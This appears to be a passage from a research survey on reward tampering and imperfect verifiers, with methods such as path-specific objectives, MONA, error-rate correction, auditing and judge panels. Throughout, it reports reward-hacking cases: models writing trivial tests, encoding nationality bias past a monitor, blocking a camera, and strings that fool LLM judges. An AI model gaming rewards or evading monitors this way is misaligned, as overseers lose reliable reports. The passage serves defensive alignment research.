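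Hibbard proposed in 2012 that designers compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, meaning the internal summary of past observations that it uses to predict future ones. When the agent tries to add a fifth fake object, the camera clears and the real squares become visible again. To predict its observations well, the agent therefore has to keep track of the real diamonds even while its view is full of fakes, so a reward based on its beliefs can ignore the fakes.

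This requires the reward function to interpret the beliefs correctly. One predictive model might encode 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the second. As before, an agent that plans for such a switch may try to prevent it. An agent that ignores later changes has no reason to influence its predictive model, provided the model is private and the reward function is fixed. The design also fails if no possible observation would reveal the truth about the diamonds, because the agent could then make accurate predictions without having accurate beliefs about them.

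Everitt, Hutter and colleagues argue that a suitable belief-based reward exists for their gridworld, but they do not train one. Recent language models show the underlying problem. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested several models in a gridworld about watering tomatoes. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 but a true reward of 3.41. Çağatan and Zhao interpret this gap as the model exploiting its observations. The prompts did not state the goal, so some of the gap may reflect confusion about the task.

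### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) puts several of these designs into one framework. It separates the *delicate* part of the world, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately, from the rest. A person's political beliefs are one example. The reward function's code is another, since an agent that changes the code can also remove any penalty for changing it.

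Let Z(ā) be the course that the delicate part would take under some default action ā. The agent chooses the action a with the highest expected value of

U(a, Z(ā))

where U is the total reward. The action has its usual effect on everything else, but for scoring purposes the delicate part behaves as if the agent had taken the default action. Designers can obtain Z(ā) by simulating a trusted policy, by assuming a rule for how Z normally changes, or by freezing Z at its current value. Farquhar and colleagues classify current-reward-function optimisation as freezing and the counterfactual design as simulating a trusted policy. Decoupled approval also fits, with a second draw from the agent's own policy as the default.

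In the simplest test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10, while an agent whose objective treats the person's position as fixed takes the long path.

Removing the incentive does not prevent accidents. When the second agent acted at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then took the newly opened short path. It averaged 0.9 on a score that deducts 11 for each push, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent.

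A simulation of content recommendation shows a more persistent problem. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, and an ordinary system gains by making their tastes more predictable. Across 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations moved the preferences somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that an agent with no reason to influence it is unlikely to damage it by accident. They say earlier designs had left this condition unstated. A camera that a robot's arm keeps knocking out of line would fail it.

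### The same calculation in mediation analysis

Epidemiologists ask a similar question when they want to know how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. Let Y(a, m) be the outcome under treatment a with the mediator set to m, and let M(a) be the value that the mediator takes under treatment a. Two common ways to leave the mediator out, when comparing a with a reference treatment a′, are

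Controlled direct effect = E[Y(a, m)] − E[Y(a′, m)]

Natural direct effect = E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′, M(a′))]

In the multiple sclerosis trial, we can treat the neurologist's score as the outcome and the neurologist's belief about the treatment as the mediator. The controlled effect compares the scores that both groups would get from a neurologist who doesn't know the treatment, which is the comparison a blinded trial makes. The natural effect, with placebo as the reference, compares the scores both groups would get if the neurologist held whatever beliefs he or she would have formed about a patient on placebo.

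Two of the designs fit these definitions exactly for a single decision if the observed reward is the outcome and the reward function is the mediator. Scoring every action with today's reward function measures a controlled direct effect, because it holds the mediator at its current value. Scoring every action with the function that a safe policy would have produced measures a natural direct effect, with the safe policy as the reference treatment. Path-specific objectives also fit over many steps, because Farquhar and colleagues took their definition from Judea Pearl's work on path-specific effects. The link to controlled and natural effects comes from comparing the definitions.

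The other designs match less well. An agent that plans for later changes holds the reward function fixed when it scores outcomes but not when it predicts its own later actions, so its objective leaves out only part of the mediator's influence. Direct learning and belief-based rewards replace the measurement with an estimate of the thing measured, which is closer to correcting a faulty record than to blocking a path. The purposes also differ, since an epidemiologist estimates a direct effect among people who have already had their treatments, whereas developers train an agent to maximise that effect. Maximising it can lead the agent to actions for which the estimate is poor.

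A controlled effect depends on the fixed value the analyst chooses for the mediator. In the gridworld, pushing one rock into the goal area has a direct effect of +1 under the initial settings and −1 under the corrected ones. Holding the measuring process fixed removes the effect of tampering from the comparison, but any errors in that process remain.

### What designers need to know

Estimating a controlled effect also requires less knowledge than estimating a natural effect. According to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), two of the four assumptions behind natural effects are enough for a controlled effect. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists the four. The first three are that the analyst has measured enough to remove confounding between treatment and outcome, treatment and mediator, and mediator and outcome. The fourth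 is that, given those measurements, the outcome Y(a, m) is independent of the value M(a′) that the mediator would have had under the other treatment.

Nobody can check this last assumption directly, because no patient receives both treatments at once, and randomisation doesn't solve this problem. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) explains that a natural effect involves the outcome under one treatment with the mediator value from the other, a combination that never occurs. Without further assumptions, a trial can give only a range for the effect.

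Repeated decisions make the effects harder to identify. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) describes confounding as almost guaranteed in studies over time, because early effects of the exposure influence both the mediator and the outcome. In the gridworld, the agent's first move has such an effect because it determines where the agent stands, which affects both the settings it can reach and the rocks it can push. Farquhar and colleagues accept that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects their objective needs. They can compute those effects in a simulator, or outside one if they make stronger assumptions.

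When the reward function is a computer program, much of this difficulty disappears. Developers can save a copy and run it on any outcome, recorded or simulated, so they do not have to estimate what the old function would have returned. They cannot save a copy of a human rater, so they need a model of that person to calculate how they would have judged an answer before a persuasive conversation. A camera presents a similar problem, because its input is the physical scene, which nobody can restore exactly.

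### Leaving out later rewards

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, avoids the need to predict an untampered channel. At each step, the agent maximises only

immediate reward + approval

where the overseer's approval again accounts for long-term consequences. Later rewards don't count, so the agent gains nothing by spending one step weakening the measurement that will apply at the next, unless the overseer approves of that step. This design cuts more than the tampering path. It also removes the legitimate path from an action through later states to later rewards, and the overseer's foresight has to take its place.

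*MONA* compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the problem. After about 500 steps, ordinary training had produced strong reward hacking. For a sorting problem, the model wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Across ten runs per method, the MONA models scored lower on their own tests but higher on separate, high-quality ones. The prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and this may have affected what it learned.

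In another setting, the model summarised a loan application, then decided whether to approve it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that the correct answer always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored about 0.4 and ordinary training scored higher, while monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both methods. The ordinarily trained model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, for whom the correct decision was rejection, than for Welsh ones. Swapping the nationalities sharply reduced this model's performance, but not MONA's.

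The last setting is a gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode, but it can block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) extracted the final rates from the released data. The reward hacking rate was 91.5% with ordinary training and 0.0% with MONA, and the MONA agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Training with MONA also removed the hack from an agent that always blocked the camera at the start, so MONA's success doesn't depend on the agent never discovering the hack.

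### Approval that depends on results

These results hold only if approval comes from the overseer's own judgement. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers instead based approval on the decision a fixed copy of a model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to influence that model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions. At the extreme, if the overseer waits for the final reward and passes it back as approval, the method is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

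Approval from a perfect overseer is unrealistic, so Heath replaced it with classifiers trained to recognise intended and hacking behaviour. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations were run only once. An agent that can barely do the task may also be unable to hack it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

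Even with a good overseer, an agent trained with MONA will not learn an excellent strategy whose value the overseer cannot foresee, such as move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. *MONA* therefore does not recommend the method for current systems and presents it as preparation for much more capable ones.

### When the channel is already wrong

Removing an agent's reason to change its reward channel does not repair faults already in the channel. In the boat race, an agent that evaluated future outcomes with its current reward function would still circle in the lagoon. If it also planned for later changes to that function, it could have a reason to stop anyone from fixing the code.

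MONA leaves a similar gap because it does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the stored answer. A chatbot that flatters its user needs only one reply to earn a high rating. Even in the rocks-and-diamonds world, if a rock already lies in the goal area and its setting is −1, stepping on that setting raises the next reward by 2, and only the overseer's disapproval would discourage the agent from doing so.

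Direct learning and the counterfactual design can correct a faulty reward function, but only by relying on the user. If the user mistakes a convincing fake for a diamond, the correction will contain the same mistake, even if the agent did nothing to cause it.

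## Can the error rates be estimated and corrected for?

When epidemiologists cannot repair a faulty record, they can still measure how often it is wrong and adjust their results. This requires a validation sample, a subset of cases whose true outcomes they also establish by a trusted method. Comparing the two sets of results gives the false-positive rate f and the false-negative rate m. AI developers could do the same for a verifier by having experts examine a sample of an agent's work without a time limit.

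### Correcting an observed success rate

If all actions share the same error rates, the observed success rate is f plus J times the true one. Rearranging gives the standard correction:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / J

Suppose the developers validated a sample of ordinary work before any tampering and found f = 0.1 and J = 0.7. The table applies this correction to the three actions from the earlier example and to a weaker form of tampering that gets 60% of failures past the checker.

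| Action | Observed rate | Corrected with f = 0.1, J = 0.7 | Corrected with the action's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful solution | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hasty solution | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Tampering (f = 0.9, J = 0.1) | 0.91 | 1.16 | 0.10 |
| Weaker tampering (f = 0.6, J = 0.4) | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

Correcting with the pooled error rates recovers the true success rates of the two honest actions, but it gives tampering a success rate of 116% and still ranks it first. The correction subtracts the same number from every observed rate and divides by the same positive number, so it cannot change the order of any two actions.

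An impossible value at least shows that the error rates do not fit. If m is 0.2, even an action that always succeeded would have an observed rate of only 0.8, not 0.91. This check misses the weaker tampering, because 0.77 is a plausible success rate.

Separate rates solve the problem in principle, but the corrected estimate is imprecise when J is small. Suppose experts check 100 tampering outputs and find about 90 failures. The resulting estimate of f has a standard error of about 0.03, which becomes nearly 0.3 in the corrected success rate because J is only 0.1. Counting the successes among the 100 checked outputs gives a standard error of 0.03, so the developers would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the checker's scores.

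### Testing whether the errors differ

A trial of an exercise programme for breast cancer survivors shows how researchers can test for differential error. In *Accelerometer measurement error in a randomized physical activity intervention trial* (Rogers, Midthune and colleagues, 2025), participants wore a device on the hip that estimated the energy they spent on physical activity. Earlier work suggested that such devices overestimate energy use as people become fitter. The programme could improve fitness, so it might have changed the device's error as well as the participants' activity.

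The analysis covered 290 participants, 82 of whom also provided more trustworthy measurements. These 82 drank water containing rare isotopes, and the researchers used urine samples from the next 10 days to estimate their total energy use, then subtracted the energy that the body uses at rest and for digestion. They found no evidence that the device's error differed between the two arms of the trial (p = 0.86), although 82 people may be too few to reveal a modest difference. But the error depended on the true level of activity, and it made the programme look less effective than it was. Correcting for it raised the estimated benefit from 48 to 77 kilocalories a day, but widened the 95% interval from 22–75 to 31–125.

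Guerdan and colleagues allow the rates to differ from the start. Their treatment-conditional error model gives each treatment t its own rates:

observed rate under t = f_t + J_t × (true rate under t)

In their care programme, the false-positive rate for the whole population was 0.37 and the false-negative rate was 0.38. These rates were almost the same as for patients outside the programme, because few patients were enrolled. Suppose 30% of patients in each group have high medical need. The cost records would then show high need for 44% of patients outside the programme and 71% of those enrolled. Correcting these figures with the whole-population rates gives about 29% and 136%, while correcting them with each group's own rates gives the correct 30% for both.

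The model assumes that, within each treatment, the error rates are the same for every kind of patient. It also assumes that the recorded characteristics account for why some patients received the treatment, and that every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment. When there is no validation sample, Guerdan and colleagues estimate the rates from cases whose true probability they can assume. For example, if experts know that one kind of patient never has high need, the observed rate for those patients equals f_t.

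An agent can produce an endless variety of outputs, whereas a hospital has only a few treatments to validate. The developers have to sort the outputs into types, and they pool any tampering they fail to recognise with honest work. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a step towards handling this variety in evaluation. It builds a language-model judge's error rates into the performance estimate and lets them differ between regions of the output space. Guerdan and colleagues did not design their approach for agents in training, and their related framework, *Ground(less) Truth*, explicitly excludes reinforcement learning.

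### Correcting rewards during training

Training needs a corrected score for each output, not only a corrected average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections. The backward correction replaces the observed reward R with

(R − f) / J

If f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, a passing output now receives a reward of 1.29 and a failing one receives −0.14. Correct outputs pass 80% of the time, so their average reward is 1. Wrong outputs pass 10% of the time, so their average reward is 0. The corrected reward therefore equals the true reward on average, but dividing by a small J makes individual rewards very noisy.

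The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, m, and doesn't involve dividing by J. It weights the terms in the update so that the average update points in the direction that true rewards would give. It does this with weights of m for a pass and m − 1 for a failure. In the example, these are 0.2 and −0.8. Correct outputs then average 0 and wrong ones average −0.7, so training favours the correct ones. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the forward correction converged faster than the backward one and was more stable under heavy noise.

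During training, *Checking the Checkers* estimates m, the share of correct answers that a rule-based checker rejects, by sending some of the rejected answers to a small language model. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, nearly all of them correct. If the language model examines 60 of the 600 rejected answers and finds 10 correct, the checker has probably rejected about 100 correct answers, so m is about 100/500, or 0.2. In a test where the checker's false negatives depended on the format of the answer, the paper reports a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, the gains were between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

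El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, estimate both rates before training begins:

1. Set aside 20% of the training questions, with their correct answers.
2. Spoil half of the answers by changing numbers in maths solutions or adding bugs to programs.
3. Run the reward model on all of them and count its mistakes to estimate f and m.
4. Train on the remaining questions, applying the backward correction to every reward.

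GRPO would normally cancel this correction, because subtracting the group's average removes f and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes J. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. The table shows final accuracy with Dr. GRPO. All rows except the last two are for school maths problems.

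| Model and source of error | Uncorrected | Corrected | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, random flips (f = 0.1, m = 0.2) | 69.4% | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, random flips (f = 0.1, m = 0.2) | 59.8% | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, real reward model (f = 0.02, m = 0.39) | 70.9% | 73.2% | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, real reward model (f = 0.02, m = 0.39) | 52.5% | 59.2% | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, real reward model for code (f = 0.53, m = 0.23) | 9.0% | 10.5% | – |
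| Llama-3.2-1B, real reward model for code (f = 0.53, m = 0.23) | 8.6% | 8.7% | – |

The correction helped in every row, but some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the corrected reward in GRPO with the usual division by its standard deviation. By their algebra, this should be identical to uncorrected training, yet with one reward model it scored 72.8% instead of 76.5%. That 3.7-point difference is larger than most of the gains from real reward models.

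Because the experiments use one pair of error rates for all questions, the correction with Dr. GRPO multiplies every advantage by the same factor, 1/J, which is about 1.7 for the maths reward model in the table. This gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the original model, but it doesn't change which answers training favours.

### Errors that the corrections leave in place

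These corrections assume that a verifier's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is correct. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nobody has tested either team's method against false positives that a model can learn to trigger. The algebra gives little reason to expect either method to work. If a verifier accepts anything containing "python", the backward correction changes the reward for using that word from 1 to 1.29, so using it still gets the highest reward. *Where the Verifier Fails* notes that the corrections need only the error rates, but that the pattern of errors also matters when they are systematic.

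If the answer key to a question is wrong, correct answers fail and answers that match the key pass, so J is negative for that question. J is still positive on average if most keys are right. A correction based on that average strengthens the reward for every question, including the reward for wrong answers on questions with wrong keys.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the forward correction on maths problems for which half the answer keys were wrong. It did about as well as ordinary GRPO, and both scored over 3 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct keys did. *Checking the Checkers* adds that the correction failed even though the researchers supplied the true error rates.

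Checking the answer keys was more useful. Zhu and Kang re-examined a dataset of supposedly wrong keys from earlier research and found that at least 16% were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others a checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form of the correct answer. The earlier research had therefore overestimated how well models learn from wrong keys. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro and an automated judge to remove the correct keys, then checked a sample of 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. They found no mistakes, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

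They also checked 600 examples from a widely used dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

### Error rates that change with the model

Even a good estimate of f can become outdated during training. Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are correct, 4% are wrong but accepted, and 36% are wrong and rejected. The false-positive rate is 4/40, or 0.1. If training shifts the model towards mistakes that the verifier accepts, the shares might become 60%, 20% and 20%. The false-positive rate is now 0.5, although the verifier has not changed.

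Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training increases the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so training pushes harder towards them as they become more common. Whether the share grows also depends on what else the model learns. Changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more than correct answers, or less. If they favour accepted errors much less, the share can fall.

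The best evidence that error rates depend on the model being judged comes from tests outside training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without an answer key. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepted, was 32% for solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The mix of problems doesn't explain the difference, because the comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

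Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models made more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The experiment did not reward the models for misleading the judge, so a verifier's false-positive rate can rise without any tampering.

Suppose developers measured a false-positive rate of 0.32 early in training and kept using it after the rate had risen to 0.83. If the false-negative rate stays at 0.05 and the model always solves 40% of problems, its observed success rate will rise from 57% to 88%. Correcting both figures with the original error rates gives 40% and 89%, so the model's success rate will seem to have more than doubled even though it hasn't changed.

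The false-negative rate also varies, but mainly with problem difficulty. Judges often solve a problem themselves and compare answers, so they may reject a correct solution when their own is wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false negatives involved such a mistake. A single rate for all problems would therefore be too low for hard ones and too high for easy ones.

Qwen3-32B is a different model from Llama-3.1-8B, not a later stage of its training, so these figures don't measure how quickly the rates change during reinforcement learning. They also come from judges without an answer key. *Checking the Checkers* treats a similar change in verifiers that have a key as a hypothesis. El Mansouri and colleagues' procedure is vulnerable to this problem from the start, because it estimates f from answers the researchers deliberately spoiled. The model's own mistakes may be harder to spot, and they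 may change as it learns.

### The cost of repeated validation

The obvious remedy is to validate a fresh sample of the current model's outputs at regular intervals. *Checking the Checkers* recommends reporting a verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Estimating a false-positive rate to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 140 wrong outputs if the rate is 0.1 and about 380 if it is 0.5. Doing this 20 times during training would require thousands of expert judgements.

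Even a random sample of 300 outputs reveals little about rare behaviour. If the agent tampers in 1% of its outputs, the sample will contain three examples on average, and there is a 5% chance that it will contain none.

Developers could reduce the cost by combining a few expert labels with many automatic scores. In prediction-powered inference, they take the average score of a large number of outputs and add the average difference between the expert label and the score in a small random sample:

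estimate = average of R over all outputs + average of (R* − R) over checked outputs

For the tampering action, the average score is 0.91. If experts check 100 outputs and find that 10 are correct while 91 passed, the average difference between correctness and score is −0.81, and adding it to the average score gives an estimate of 0.10. The method doesn't require known error rates, and the errors can depend on the output in any way, provided that the checked outputs are a random sample of those the developers want to evaluate.

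A refined version gives the scores less weight when they are less informative. If automatic scores are unlimited, it reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between score and truth. The reduction is 47% for the careful solution but only 1% for the tampering action, where the verifier is least trustworthy and its scores barely correlate with correctness.

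Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can save more than half of the labels. Suppose a model gets 5% of answers wrong, and the judge misgrades 5% of all the answers. Even if the judge catches every wrong answer, half of the answers it rejects will be correct. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the true labels is then 0.47, so it saves 47% of the labels. Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in practice. This is a serious restriction for developers of the most capable models, who may have no judge better than the model they want to test.

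### Auditing outputs during training

Prediction-powered inference estimates a model's average performance, but a similar calculation can correct individual rewards. Developers could audit a random share a of all outputs and give each audited output a reward of

R + (R* − R) / a

Other outputs would keep their observed reward. With a = 0.01, a failed solution that passes by tampering earns 1 if nobody audits it and −99 if somebody does. Its average reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0, which is its true reward.

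This correction follows from inverse-probability weighting and works even if the error depends on the agent's action. But the agent will tamper 99 times, on average, before an audit catches it, and training will reinforce tampering in the meantime. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also shrink the large penalty.

Moya and colleagues instead use audits to correct each update to the model. They prove that no method based only on the verifier's results can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. As in Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues' theorem, the data would look the same if the correct and wrong accepted answers changed places, but audits distinguish the two cases. The correction uses the audited answers to push the model away from accepted errors and towards correct answers. It achieves both if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push towards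 errors. In their language-model experiment, correctness fell as the verifier's reward rose, and the correction reversed this even though they audited only some of the answers.

How much auditing a developer would need depends on the fault. *Checking the Checkers* describes a test in which Egashira and colleagues replaced a faulty verifier with the true reward at regular intervals. With a fault that caused a plateau, using the true reward on every tenth step was enough to reduce the plateau to a delay. With a fault that caused a collapse, preventing it took the true reward on every second step, and the model still kept producing the trigger. Which cases the developer audits can matter as much as how many. In another study the survey covers, models trained on their own majority answers. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems,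 but not when they chose them at random.

Developers can also use what they find to repair the verifier. In Zhang's study of short Python tasks, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the rewards for wrong programs. Faults in a language-model judge are harder to eliminate. In one study in the survey, researchers retrained a judge to reject meaningless strings it had accepted. This prevented all eight of the collapses they had seen in training, but a new search found other strings that made the repaired judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers.

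## What can be learned when nobody can check the true reward?

Audits and validation samples depend on someone who can tell good work from bad, and for some tasks nobody can. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a disease has no perfect test. They can still compare several imperfect measurements, look for effects that cannot be real, or work out how large an error would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Each of these methods relies on an assumption instead of a trusted label, and an agent that tampers may violate that assumption.

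### Two imperfect checkers

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests without knowing who has the disease. The method is a latent-class model, which treats the true outcome as a hidden category that explains why the tests agree. It needs two groups of patients with different rates of the disease.

For an agent, the tests become checkers and the groups become sets of tasks. Suppose two checkers score the same outputs:

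| Verdicts | Task set A | Task set B |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 38.8% | 13.6% |
| Only the first passes | 13.2% | 10.4% |
| Only the second passes | 13.2% | 10.4% |
| Neither passes | 34.8% | 65.6% |

The four shares in each set add up to 100%, so any three of them determine the fourth. The two sets therefore give six independent numbers for six unknowns: two error rates for each of the two checkers and a true success rate for each set.

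In set A, each checker passes 52% of the outputs. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass about 27%, but in fact both pass 38.8%. The model attributes the extra agreement to the true outcome, which affects both verdicts:

first verdict ← R* → second verdict

The shares then fit f = 0.1 and m = 0.2 for both checkers, with true success rates of 60% in set A and 20% in set B. They also fit a second solution, with success and failure swapped, in which Youden's J is negative. To rule it out, the analyst must assume the checkers do better than chance.

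The model requires each checker to have the same error rates in both sets. Easy and hard tasks would have different success rates, but the checkers' error rates may also differ between them. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one verifier without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

It also requires the two checkers' errors to be independent, given the true outcome. If the checkers always give the same verdict, independent errors can explain their agreement only if neither checker ever errs. The model would therefore report error rates of zero, even if both checkers accepted every wrong answer containing a certain phrase. An agent that overwrites both verdicts also makes them agree, and the model would count its passes as successes.

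### Seeing a state's reward from elsewhere

Decoupled feedback, unlike ordinary feedback, also gives an agent reward readings for states it is not in. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person how much standing in the shower is really worth.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues work through an example with two states, s₁ and s₂. Each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. A corrupt state can falsify any reading the agent takes there.

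| Feedback | Readings taken in s₁ | Readings taken in s₂ | True rewards (s₁, s₂) that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | s₁ = 0, s₂ = 1 | s₁ = 0, s₂ = 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | s₁ = 0 | s₂ = 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the agent can infer that the readings are correct, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, and it knows that at most one is. With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), because that would make both readings false.

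This agent was lucky that the two sets of readings agreed. If they had disagreed about s₂, it could not have known which to believe, but readings from a third state would have shown which was correct. By the general theorem, the agent can learn the true reward of every state if at most q states are corrupt and it can observe each state either from one that the designers know to be safe or from more than 2q states. At most q of any 2q + 1 readings are false, so a majority vote gives the right answer.

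Under these conditions, the Bayesian agent that could fail almost completely with ordinary feedback does well in the long run, as its regret per step shrinks towards zero. The proof doesn't show that the agent learns quickly. With ten states, four actions and an average of at most five steps to get from any state to any other, the proof's upper limit on the expected learning time is about 21 billion steps.

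Unlike Hui and Walter's method, the theorem does not require errors to be independent. The corrupt states can all report the same false value, because only their number matters. The designers do need a reliable upper limit on that number. They may have one when the errors come from sensors that fail in particular places. But a person carries a mistaken belief from room to room, so asking that person in 100 rooms still gives the robot only one source.

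The source of feedback also determines how many states it covers. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues expect that careful human evaluations, given while the agent is back in its laboratory, would meet the condition in realistic settings, and that stories would too. Stories can describe almost any situation, and the agent can receive them almost anywhere. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable because it mostly tells the agent about states near its current one.

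The theorem assumes that the set of corrupt states never changes. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent's own actions can change which states are corrupt. An agent that tampers with one information source after another could exceed any limit the designers set.

### Judges that share their mistakes

Developers who use language models as judges often take a majority vote among several of them. If three judges each err on 10% of outputs, and their errors are independent, the majority errs when two or three of them are wrong:

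3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The majority vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8% if the three err independently, but the rate stays at 10% if they all err on the same outputs.

Real judges share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the truth. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For k judges with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

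n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

so the nine judges were worth about 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items. Some of these errors may be reasonable differences of interpretation, since people also disagree about such sentences. But the judges were equivalent to only 1.99 independent judges on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, where the correct choices were fixed in advance.

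More capable judges make fewer mistakes, but they share more of them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each chose the better response in 91% to 93% of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.41 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models provided as much as about 3.5. Kohli also cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

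The effective number describes how precisely a panel estimates an average error rate, but it does not predict how accurate the panel's vote will be. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six frontier ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok.

Latent-class models do not solve the problem. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. It was 1.3 points less accurate than a simple majority vote on the main dataset and 0.8 points more accurate on another.

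Both studies needed trusted answers to measure how far the judges' errors overlapped, because judges can agree on a wrong answer as well as a right one. Even with trusted answers, the average correlation can mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that it can fall while the majority becomes less reliable if mistakes are concentrated in a small group of judges.

Neither study trained a model against its panel. An agent rewarded by majority vote gains from any output that fools most of the judges at once, so training could make their shared mistakes more common than they were in these tests.

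### An anchor in users' behaviour

Sometimes one signal is reliable in one direction, even though the others are not. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) used such a signal, called an anchor variable, to estimate whether Twitter users valued the posts they saw. Clicks and likes are ambiguous, because people click on things they later regret. But someone who presses "See less often" on a post almost certainly didn't value it.

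An anchor can reveal the false-positive rate of a click. In a simplified example, users see 10,000 posts, click on 5,000 of them and press "See less often" on 100, including 30 they had clicked on. If users who dislike a post are equally likely to press the button whether or not they clicked, then people click on about 30% of the posts they don't value, which is the false-positive rate.

To find out how many posts users valued, the developers also need to know how often users press the button when they dislike a post. If they press it 2% of the time, the 100 presses imply 5,000 unwanted posts, which received about 1,500 clicks. The other 3,500 clicks, or 70%, went to posts that users valued.

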